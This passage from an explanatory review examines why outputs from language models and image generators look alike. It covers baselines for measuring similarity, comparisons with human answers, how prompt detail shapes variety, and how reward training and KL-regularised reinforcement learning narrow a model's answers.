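Similarly, the count of eight models per group of 50 answers can't show whether the models are unusually alike, because nobody has measured the count for 25 writers known to be varied. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated what the count would be if answers didn't depend on which model wrote them. A given model would be missing from 50 random answers about 12% of the time, so on average about 22 of the 25 models would appear. Eight is closer to the minimum of 1 than to 22.

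### One favourite metaphor and many rare ones

The time metaphors are better evidence of a shared default, but not of two clusters. Of the 750 replies that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. Fire, currency, trains, glaciers and many other metaphors each appeared in 6% or less. Some replies offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

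The older replies from Jiang and colleagues' own models were more concentrated. Of 2,150 replies, 90.2% used a river metaphor, 4.5% used a thief, and 3.3% used weaving. Both collections have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no second cluster of comparable size.

This difference matters for anyone who wants more variety. The plain prompt already produces sculptors and glaciers now and then, so at least some models can produce them without retraining. Models that could produce only rivers and weavers would need retraining to add a third idea. Most of the tail came from five of the 15 models, which often replied with a menu of options, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether every model has the same tail.

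Time is also a topic that produces unusually similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics in advance, including love, travel and the Internet. Answers about time were the least varied of the 12 by average similarity within a model, and the third least varied when all the models were pooled. Four out of five answers will probably not share an idea on every open-ended prompt.

Whether 80% is too high a share for the river comparison depends on how often people would use it. The comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and models that learned from human writing might be reproducing a human habit. Identical answers raise the same question, because people completing the phrase "as busy as a" will also often give the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from online workers, but did not use the results because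 they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett did collect human answers. They chose three standard creativity tests with short, structured answers, so that similar writing styles would not be counted as similar ideas. In the first, people and models listed creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In the second, they started from a word such as "candle" and kept writing the next word that came to mind, up to 20 times. In the third, they named ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible.

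The study compared 22 models with 102 people. Because models from the same developer might resemble each other, the statistical tests used only seven models, one from each developer. The models' individual answers were at least as original as people's, but they resembled each other much more than people's answers did. Both can be true because the tests score originality by how far an answer is from the prompt, so a use for a hammer that is very far from ordinary hammering scores as original even if every model suggests it. A system prompt that asked for more creativity made the models' answers slightly more varied, but people's answers were still more varied.

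The human answers came from paid online workers, who may use chatbots themselves. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 participants for rushing or failing attention checks, and added a second reference set of human answers, collected in person before chatbots became common. Any remaining chatbot text would probably make the human group look less varied and shrink the difference between people and models. The published version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reaches the same conclusion. However, the models date from about 2024, and results from lists of words may not hold for longer writing.

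Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, extended the comparison to stories. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas and others reply with stories. For each prompt they used popular human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other so the second writer was unlikely to have borrowed from the first. Ten models each wrote two stories for the same prompts.

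The method takes one story as a reference and determines which of two other stories has the more similar plot. All three stories answer the same prompt, so the likeness that comes from the prompt largely cancels out. For the full set of 53,240 comparisons, GPT-5 broke each story down into its themes, actions and outcome, and an embedding model compared the results. On a sample of 100 comparisons, this procedure agreed with human judges 82% of the time. The human judges agreed with each other 86% of the time.

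When the reference and one of the candidates came from the same model, the procedure usually chose that candidate, and for most of the larger models it did so 80 to 90% of the time. When the reference and one candidate were written by people, it chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the human and machine candidates were equally close. So a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's.

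We would expect this if the models write stories near the middle of the human range. Suppose people's stories scatter around a central plot, at an average squared distance of 1 from it. Two independent human stories are then an average squared distance of 2 apart, while a story at the centre is only 1 from a human story on average. Central stories can therefore resemble human stories more than human stories resemble each other, even though a collection of central stories has almost no variety.

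Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that stronger models come closer to this centre. In a separate comparison limited to four leading models, a GPT-5 judge was given a person's story and chose between another person's and a model's. It chose the other person's story only 6.8% of the time. With three versions of the small model OLMo 7B, it did so 50% of the time, apparently because those models' stories were unlike people's to begin with. Both figures include only the comparisons in which the judge was most confident. People's judgements were consistent with the GPT-5 judge's, but only 11 of their comparisons used two human stories and one from a model.

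The broadest human comparison is from October 2026. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt came with about three human answers by different people. The researchers collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models, and measured the likeness with the same embedding model that Jiang and colleagues had used:

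| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The gap between the first and last rows is 0.2, but it compares one model with several people. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that many users consult the same model, whereas they would otherwise hear from different people. The fair test of whether models agree with one another compares different models with different people, and that gap is 0.093. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The other eight all included one of two very small models whose answers in languages other than English often broke down into nonsense.

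Length could explain part of the gap. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585, and longer answers have more room to cover the same obvious points. Davey and colleagues therefore cut every answer to 500 characters and compared the four-character sequences the answers shared, without using embeddings. The gap hardly changed, from 0.141 to 0.138. It also appeared with two other embedding models. But these checks covered only answers from the same model. The comparison of different models with different people used only one embedding model and did not correct for length.

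The human average of 0.657 is also lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers that express different ideas. This hints that a style common to all models may raise the stricter baseline, but the two studies used different prompts and languages, so the evidence is weak.

The result was reversed in Basque, where people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Basque was also among the languages the models translated into worst. Across the other languages too, a model that translated well into a language tended to show a larger gap between its own repetition and people's variety. Davey and colleagues do not claim that skill causes the loss of variety.

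Answers can vary little and still be ordinary. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for figures such as how many weeks late a building project may finish. Half of the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal amount. The models' answers were more uniform than people's, but they often fell within the range of what people had said. Someone who saw only one of those answers would have no reason to notice the loss of variety across the whole set.

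### Whether the likeness is rising

None of these comparisons shows a trend, because each covers models from a single period. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between March 2023 and July 2026, counting 68 in the main text and 69 in an appendix. Each model answered each of Jiang and colleagues' 100 queries once and listed unusual uses for each of ten objects once. The researchers grouped the 27 months in which these models were released into nine successive periods and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers from different providers' models within each period.

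For the lists of uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the everyday queries it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. Because some providers release far more models than others, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period, and the distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

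What the trend means is less clear. With one answer per prompt, there is no way to separate two changes: models may be moving closer to each other, or each may be repeating itself more. The second change alone can raise the likeness between models. If all embeddings have length 1, the expected similarity between models A and B is

similarity(A, B) = √w_A × √w_B × c

Here w_A and w_B are the within-model similarities, and c is the cosine between the two models' average embeddings. Suppose w is 0.64 for both models and c is 0.9. The cross-model similarity is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.58. If both models stop producing the unusual answers that lowered the average, and w rises to 0.81, the cross-model similarity rises to about 0.73 even though c has not changed.

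Qiu and colleagues, who collected many answers per prompt, found that from 2024 to 2026 models repeated themselves more and the embeddings of different models' answers moved closer together. Differences in when models used lists also fell by 39.8%. But differences in the length of their answers grew by 31.5%, and differences in how common their words were also grew.

The evidence from one-word answers is weak. Parikh ordered 58 models from six providers by release and found that later ones tended to give more common answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and how unusual the answers were. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. Part of the apparent trend may come from a change in the mix of model sizes.

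These trends also have no human baseline. Answers from different models have probably become more alike in overall content since 2023, at least on the prompts tested, but only slightly on everyday queries.

### Choosing a baseline

The right baseline depends on the question. Each of those used so far can support a different conclusion:

| Baseline | What a likeness above it shows | What remains open |
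|---|---|---|
| Answers to unrelated prompts | The answers respond to the prompt | Whether they share anything else |
| Answers to the same prompt with different ideas | The answers share ideas or wording | Whether people would share them too |
| Different people's answers to the same prompt | The models are less varied than those people | What causes the difference |
| Earlier models' answers to the same prompt | The likeness has risen | Whether it was high or low to begin with |

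The similarity between answers from the same model serves as an upper reference instead. In the multilingual study, answers from different models were clearly less similar than that, so switching models adds variety, even when both models' answers are less varied than people's.

For someone with a few outputs and no human sample, the different-idea baseline is the most practical. A person writes or selects a handful of answers to the same prompt that clearly express different ideas, and the average similarity among those answers is the floor for that prompt. The values of 0.70 and 0.72 come from one embedding model and one set of prompts, so they are not a general rule. Answers of similar length and format make the best comparison.

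Collecting human answers is worth the extra work when the claim is that models' answers are less varied than people's. The people should get the same wording and length limit as the models, and it should be clear that they wrote the answers themselves. A test of agreement between models should compare one answer per person with one answer per model. Repetition within a model has no exact human equivalent, because a person who answers the same question twice remembers the first answer.

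The number of people also matters. Davey and colleagues needed only three answers per prompt because they averaged over 390 prompts, but three answers give only three pairs, far too few to judge a single prompt. With 50 people, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points for a metaphor that half of them use. If 50% of people used the river metaphor, that sample would be enough to distinguish them from the models, at 80%, but it would not be enough if 70% of people used it.

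The people used for comparison also have to suit the task. Volunteers answering a chatbot's questions, amateur writers on a forum and paid workers taking a creativity test all produce different amounts of variety. For a dentist's landing page, the useful comparison is with pages that people designed for other dentists, since almost any two dental pages would look alike next to unrelated websites.

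## Working out how much a short prompt leaves to the model

The prompt "a landing page for a dentist" specifies the subject of the page and little else, so the colours, section order, photographs and headline have to come from somewhere else. The semantic capacity of a prompt is how much of the output its words determine. The term is only descriptive and has no standard measure or unit, but information theory sets an upper limit on how much a prompt can determine.

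### Four words and thirty decisions

Entropy comes in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A choice among eight equally likely options has an entropy of 3 bits. Suppose many people send prompts X to a model and receive outputs Y. Then

H(Y) = I(X; Y) + H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of all the outputs these people receive. I(X; Y) is the part that the prompts determine, and H(Y | X) is the part that remains when the prompt stays the same. I(X; Y) cannot exceed H(X), the entropy of the prompts, because a prompt can't convey more information than it contains.

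With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁶ possible four-word prompts, so such a prompt carries at most 53 bits. If a web page involves 30 layout decisions with eight options each, every decision takes three bits and specifying the whole page takes 90. At least 37 of those bits have to come from the model, because there are about 124 billion layouts for every possible prompt.

This limit is an average, so a single short prompt can settle nearly everything about the output if it names something the model has learned well, such as "the Mona Lisa". But short prompts can pick out only a tiny share of the possible outputs this way.

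A model could fill the gap by choosing at random or by always making the same choice. The difference matters a great deal for how alike two models' pages look. Suppose each model takes one default option 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other seven. If the two models share that default, the chance that they match on a given decision is

0.9² + 7 × (0.1 / 7)² ≈ 0.81

They then agree on about 24 of the 30 decisions. They would agree on about 4 if both chose uniformly, and on fewer than one if they had equally strong but different defaults.

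Defaults this strong also remove most of the available variety. Each decision has an entropy of only 0.75 bits instead of 3, so the whole page has 22.5 bits instead of 90. These figures are only an illustration, because real layout decisions depend on one another. A dark background rules out dark text, for example, so the true number of workable layouts is smaller.

### Estimating what a real prompt determines

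People don't pick words at random, so a real four-word prompt carries much less than 53 bits. It is hard to say how much less. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) notes that there is no model-independent measure of the semantic content of free text. As a substitute, it uses a text's total surprisal under GPT-2, an older language model, which is the sum of −log p over the text's tokens. *DynEval* (2026), a test of image generators, scores prompts by a weighted sum of nine features, including length and the number of objects and attributes.

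Both methods look only at the words. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, compared captions with the images they describe. They used a model that handles both text and images, and measured how much likelier each word of the caption became once the model had access to the image:

gain = Σ [log p(token | image, earlier tokens) − log p(token | earlier tokens)]

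A word adds little if the model could have guessed it without the image.

Chen and colleagues wrote captions for the same images in 15 formats and trained a separate image generator on each. The higher the gain, the lower the generator's final training error, with a correlation of −0.98. Longer prose captions barely changed the error, but captions with more labelled fields, such as position, lighting and the relations between objects, lowered it. The longer prose elaborated on the same facts while the extra fields added new ones, so the result doesn't prove that prose is a poor format. It does show that length is a poor guide to how much a caption specifies. For example, "A stunning, beautiful, highly polished landing page for a dentist" is twice as long as the original prompt but settles hardly any more decisions.

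Computing the gain also requires a finished image, so nobody can do it before the model has produced one. In practice, it is easier to list the visible decisions in an output and cross out those that the prompt settled.

### How strong the defaults are

The 90% figure in the layout example was an assumption. Parikh's census of 105 language models gives real figures for text, because each of its 96 prompts leaves a single decision open. The vaguest prompt, "Pick a word", drew 816 answers with 122 different words, but 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Two answers drawn at random from this pool would match at least 21% of the time, compared with 0.01% for two random picks from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

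Some defaults are as strong as 90%, but most are weaker. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer had 58%. The least concentrated category was virtues, where "honesty" led with 23%. If the shared default on every decision were 58% instead of 90%, two models would agree on about 11 of the 30 layout decisions instead of 24.

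That calculation spreads the remaining answers evenly, which real models don't do. When the models in the census didn't give the most common answer, they usually gave the same second one. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetable answers other than carrots.

A small change in wording can affect how much a prompt leaves open. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, 30% of the answers were diamond and 27% were sapphire. When 44 of the models had to name "a precious stone" instead, 88% of the answers were diamond. The two phrases mean almost the same thing, so a prompt's meaning isn't enough to predict how strongly models will favor one answer.

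People also have default answers. Parikh compared 20 of the categories with an older survey in which American students listed examples of each. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. In the 14 categories with complete data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, counting one answer per model, and 8.9 for people. The comparison is rough because the students were surveyed around 2004 and listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

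### Defaults in images

In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) measured how 12 image generators filled in details that a prompt left out. They chose 100 everyday concepts, such as a cookie or a suitcase, and used GPT-4o to write six prompts for each that mentioned the concept without describing it. Three placed it in a familiar setting and three in a strange one, such as a volcano crater. Each generator made 100 images per prompt. GPT-4o then answered questions about the images, such as what shape the cookie was. On a test set of 1,000 images, its answers matched the majority of human raters 90% of the time.

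The score for each question is the entropy of the answers divided by the highest entropy possible, so 0 means every image had the same value and 1 means all values were equally common. An attribute with eight possible values, one of which appeared in 90% of images, would score 0.25. The average scores ranged from 0.47 for the newer Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev to 0.64 for some of the older models. Most attributes were either nearly fixed or quite varied, and the averages combine these two groups.

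Rassin and colleagues call it default behaviour when one value of an attribute appears in at least 80% of the images. Between 39 and 56% of the 405 combinations of concept and attribute met this threshold, depending on the generator. These figures pool the images from all six settings, so changing the setting often did not change the default.

A low score isn't necessarily a fault, since most bananas are yellow. Rassin and colleagues therefore compared three early Stable Diffusion models with their training images. They selected captions that mentioned a concept but not the attribute being measured, such as "a cookie on a table". The training images with these captions scored 0.64 or 0.65, and the images the models generated from the same captions scored between 0.62 and 0.68. The frequencies of the individual values in the generated images correlated with those in the training images at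 0.73 to 0.88.

People rarely write "yellow banana", so captions that omit the colour mostly accompany yellow bananas. A short prompt resembles such a caption, and these models produced the typical image. They reproduced the variety of their data without narrowing it. Rassin and colleagues did not make this comparison for the newer models with scores near 0.47, so we can't tell from it whether those models' images varied less than their data.

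### What a model varies unasked and what it can do on request

A model with a strong default may still be able to produce alternatives. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested models' defaults separately from their ability to produce alternatives. They wrote 930 prompts that left a concept undescribed, such as "a table in a living room", and 14,641 versions that each added one attribute, such as "a glass table in a living room". Software estimated how strongly each image showed each attribute. For each attribute, they subtracted the average estimate for its alternatives from its own average. The difference, S, is near zero when no option dominates.

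From these differences they computed two scores. The "Does-It" score is 1 minus the average size of S for the plain prompts, so it is high when a model varies the attributes without being asked. The "Can-It" score is the average S for the attribute explicitly requested in the prompt.

All four image generators mostly made wooden tables, passenger aircraft and perched birds when the prompt left the choice open. When the prompt specified a glass table, a military aircraft or a flying bird, at least some of them produced it. Hou and Tang found the same with language models and logic puzzles.

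Teotia and colleagues also report that larger models vary less by default but follow requests better. The evidence is thin, since the Does-It score fell only from 0.815 for the smallest model to 0.785 for the largest, and the second-largest model had the best Can-It score. The individual cases are more useful because anyone can repeat them. One can check whether a feature shared by several outputs was a default by requesting an alternative and seeing whether the model supplies it.

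This check can mislead. All the models had trouble with beds "without pillows", so a request may fail because of its wording. One model drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled to draw them when asked.

For one generator whose training images were available, the preferences in the generated images had a correlation of 0.85 with those in the training images. The frequency of an attribute in the training data does not fully explain the defaults, though, because the generator rarely drew flying birds unless prompted to, even though they were fairly common in the data.

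### Prompts that convey nothing to the model

The extreme case is an empty prompt. Given one, the image model studied in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) generated a portrait, probably because people are so common in captioned photographs.

A prompt with unusual words can also have high surprisal but determine almost nothing about the output, because the model has learned no associations with them. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) gave the image generator Midjourney 130 prompts of this kind, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Ten pictures kept recurring with small variations, including one of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The researchers call these default images, meaning similar pictures that appear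 in response to unrelated prompts.

All these images used the same seed, the number that fixes an image's random starting point. Images made with other seeds shared only some of the motifs, so the fixed seed made the images look more alike than a user would normally find them.

The team then looked for default images in 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made with prompts of up to 25 characters. They grouped pictures with similar embeddings and kept the groups whose prompts had little in common in wording or meaning. This left 4,715 groups containing just under 5% of the pictures. That share doesn't estimate how common default images are on Midjourney, because it depends on the thresholds and includes only short prompts. Some of the groups may be false alarms. Fewer than half of the prompts appeared to be in English, and the model that compared their meanings was built mainly for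 English, so it may have missed prompts that meant the same thing in different languages.

Default images are easy to overlook. Simonen and colleagues surveyed 48 people, showing them a picture with a prompt that described a woman with a raven on her head. The actual prompt contained the nonsense word "Greagoft" instead of "raven". Average satisfaction was 4.9 out of 7, slightly higher than the 4.6 for another picture shown with its true prompt. When a similar swap changed a picture more noticeably, satisfaction was only 2.6.

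### Detailed prompts can reduce variety too

The evidence so far suggests that vague prompts produce similar outputs, but studies that vary prompt detail find that more detail makes the images more alike.

In *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2026) generated sets of images from captions with different amounts of detail. For one collection of web images, the median caption length rose from one word to eight. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, the captions moved from broad categories to narrow ones. In both cases, the Vendi score of images from a single prompt fell as the prompts became more detailed. With much longer captions from a third collection, variety fell further, then levelled off at about 30 words for most of the models. The images also matched the longer prompts less well, so the models were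 probably ignoring some of the added details.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, extended this to prompts of 250 to 450 words. They generated images from six seeds using only the first sentence of a prompt, then the first three sentences, then the whole prompt. The Vendi score fell at each step for every model tested. With the full prompts, one of the models, Qwen-Image, averaged 1.32 by one set of embeddings, close to the minimum of 1.

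Ruan and colleagues explain the drop with an inequality. If c_s is a short prompt and c_l is a longer version of it, then

H(output | c_l) ≤ H(output | c_s)

Each added detail rules out some images, so adding detail reduces variety on average over the details that someone might add, but a particular detail can increase it. When Parikh asked 44 models to name a fruit, they gave four different answers. When asked for "an unusual fruit", they gave 12, although durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers. The word "unusual" ruled out the strong default, so the longer prompt produced more variety.

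The inequality also doesn't fully explain what Ruan and colleagues saw. In one example, a prompt with details such as soft daylight and a shimmering silk gown also made the hairstyles and backgrounds more alike, although it specified neither. Details seem to bring in associated defaults, so a silk gown probably leads the model to a certain kind of hairstyle and room.

### Three measures of variety

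These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. In the layout example, suppose everyone types the same short prompt, which settles none of the 30 decisions, and the models take a shared default 90% of the time. Suppose instead that each person writes a detailed prompt that settles 25 of the decisions, that people's wishes are independent and evenly spread, and that the models follow every instruction. The defaults then affect only the remaining five.

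| | Same short prompt | Different detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among outputs from one prompt | 22.5 bits | 3.75 bits |
| Unused variety among the open decisions | 67.5 bits | 11.25 bits |
| Variety across all users' outputs | 22.5 bits | 78.75 bits |
| Matching decisions in two outputs from one prompt | 24 | 29 |
| Matching decisions in two users' outputs | 24 | 7 |

The detailed prompts make repeated outputs from one prompt more alike, as Zhang and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues found, but they make the outputs different users get much less alike. Most of the matches between outputs from one detailed prompt are things the user requested, whereas nearly all the matches from the short prompt come from the model's defaults.

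A detailed prompt should produce a narrower set of images because fewer real images fit it, so the model's variety also needs to be compared with that of real data. The table is based on the assumption that real pages use all the options equally, which makes the unused variety equal to the gap between the model's pages and real ones. The more detailed prompt reduces that gap from 67.5 bits to 11.25, although the model uses a quarter of the available variety in both cases.

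To make this comparison with real images, Zhang and colleagues found at least 20 that fitted each caption. For the web images, the generated sets were less varied than the real ones, and the gap narrowed slightly as the captions became more detailed. ImageNet did not show this pattern, possibly because its images underrepresent the broad categories. For instance, a generator can draw a mandolin when the prompt is "stringed instrument", but ImageNet has no mandolins. In both collections, more detailed prompts tended to raise coverage, the share of real images that had a similar generated image.

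A small experiment in the same study suggests why general prompts are difficult. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on four clusters of points labelled "white dog", "white cat", "black dog" and "black cat", and then asked for "cat". This kind of model, a diffusion model, starts from noise and repeatedly moves it in a direction s that makes it likelier under the prompt. If white and black cats are equally common, the correct direction at a point x is

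s(x | cat) = w · s(x | white cat) + (1 − w) · s(x | black cat)

w = p(x | white cat) / (p(x | white cat) + p(x | black cat))

The model learns the two directions but not the weight w. Near the white cats, w should be close to 1. If the model instead gives both directions equal weight, the points move towards the empty space between the clusters. The generated points had a Vendi score of 1.43, compared with 1.82 for the real ones. When the model was set to follow the prompt more strongly, the score fell to 1.03.

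The reverse task was easier. A model trained on "black", "white", "cat" and "dog" could produce a black dog by adding directions it had already learned, with no unknown weight. The problem is probably milder for real image generators, because they are trained on at least some short captions, whereas the first model was never trained on "cat" by itself.

The claim that short prompts lead to look-alike results is about variety across users, who leave the same decisions open when they type similar short prompts and so get the same defaults. It does not mean that one short prompt, run repeatedly, produces less variety than a long one. Simonen and colleagues also note that short prompts gave more varied images because they placed fewer constraints on the model.

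Neither of the two studies of prompt detail measured this. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from an analysis of about six million prompts on CivitAI, a site where people share image models and pictures. The more similarly people worded their prompts, the more alike the images were. Exact repeats made up 40 to 50% of submissions each month, but many came from one person running the same prompt again, so this figure doesn't show how often different people made the same request.

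Many of the prompts on CivitAI were long but relied on stock phrases such as "masterpiece, best quality" and "looking at viewer". A long prompt copied from other users makes an image no more distinctive than a short one does. Variety across users depends on how many details of the image each user specifies differently from other users.

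## Finding where in training a language model acquires its default answer

Language models often compare time to a river. An account of how training produces this default has to explain both why a model gives the answer so often and why the answer is a river rather than a glacier. Several kinds of post-training make a model repeat its most likely answer more often, but this makes two models less alike if they start with different answers. The similarity between different companies' models therefore depends on where the most likely answer comes from, and researchers disagree about how far it is settled before post-training.

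### The distribution that reward training aims for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict people's ratings. It gives each answer y a score r(y). They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage. If π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's, the training maximises

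E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(y)] is the average score of the model's answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over those answers. It is zero when π and π_ref are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

The optimum has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check the result, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute it into the quantity being maximised, which becomes

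β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only distribution that maximizes the objective.

Dividing the optimum for one answer by the optimum for another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings have a single-peaked optimum, so a model that collapses may be doing what its training rewards. At that optimum, the odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 22,000. When β is 0.1, the same advantage multiplies them by only 1.1. Reward models rarely give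 two good answers the same score, so a weak penalty can turn a trivial difference into a near-certain choice.

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the reference model. Equal rewards are common when software checks the answers and gives every correct one the same reward. If the reference model gives one correct solution nine times as often as another, so does the optimum, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that changing β doesn't make the rarer solution relatively more common. The paper's title is a little too strong in this case, because the optimum doesn't increase the existing imbalance among correct answers, so any further narrowing needs another cause.

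### Raters who prefer typical text

People's ratings may supply that cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from psychological research that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call the resulting tilt in ratings typicality bias, and model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, the reference model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

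π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so training raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. Any α above zero sharpens the distribution. For one-token answers, a power of 5 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.2. This sharpening matters most for requests such as jokes and metaphors, where many answers are about equally good and typicality determines which ones the model favors.

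To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating rises by 17 to 19 percentage points when its advantage in typicality rises from one standard deviation below average to one above.

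In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54 to 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. These comparisons did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one dataset, so they are weaker evidence about people. Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable, so part of α may measure quality instead of bias.

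The estimate also can't be used directly in the exponent, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the fit used the average per token. If every answer has 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06. For one-token answers it would be 6.7, if the same weight applied to such short answers, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. The ratings do seem to favour typical text, but how much this sharpens a finished model's distribution is unknown.

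### When sharpening makes two models agree

Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers and the effect is strong, with α four times β, so training raises each probability to the power 5. Model A starts with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20% for the three answers. Model B has the same most likely answer, while model C has the first two answers in reverse order.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
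|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharpening | 50, 30, 20% | 45, 35, 20% | 30, 50, 20% |
| After sharpening | 92, 7, 1% | 77, 22, 1% | 7, 92, 1% |
| Chance of matching an answer from A, before | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Chance of matching an answer from A, after | 85% | 72% | 13% |

In the last two rows, model A's within-model repetition rises from 38% to 85%. Model C becomes just as repetitive. Before sharpening, B and C agree with A almost equally often, and a reader could hardly tell from a few answers which of them shares A's favourite. Afterwards, B agrees with A on 72% of requests and C on 13%. Sharpening therefore makes models more alike only where they already share a favourite.

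This could explain why tuned models agree more on a random number from 1 to 10 than on one from 1 to 100. If 7 is clearly the most common choice from 1 to 10 in human writing, most base models will learn to rank it first. From 1 to 100, the most common choices may be so close in frequency that small differences in training data change which one a model ranks first, and sharpening then enlarges the differences between models.

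### Narrowing without biased raters

The formula for the optimum does not describe how training reaches it, and some developers leave out the penalty. Variety can then disappear even when all correct answers receive the same reward.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer language model to find routes through a network of 100 points. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct route and 0 for any other. Without a penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, but its routes kept becoming less varied afterwards until it produced only one for each pair of points. With the penalty, it kept producing many routes but was less accurate.

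The loss continues even though the average update is zero once every route is correct, because each individual update depends on which routes the model happened to draw. A route that comes up often by luck becomes more likely, and one whose probability falls close to zero rarely comes up again to recover. Gene variants disappear from small populations in a similar way. This version of the process depends on the training method. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, scores each answer against the average of its group, so a group of all correct answers produces no reward-based update.

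Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more systematic effect. In an idealised model of training, the probabilities of two answers change relative to each other at the rate

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Here a is an answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a wrong one has the other 20%. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the wrong one, the average is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the more common one gets a push of 0.10, while the other gets 0.06. If we solve the equations from this starting point, the more common answer goes from 1.7 times as likely as the other to about three times as likely by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 2%.

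Sinha and colleagues' claim that the collapse is inevitable needs qualifying for equally good answers, because the advantage shrinks as wrong answers disappear and the gap widens more and more slowly. A penalty for leaving the reference model also pulls the ratio back towards its starting value. Still, an experiment supports the basic mechanism. In a grid with four equally rewarded regions, a model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region. When they divided each reward by the frequency of that outcome, the trained model covered all four.

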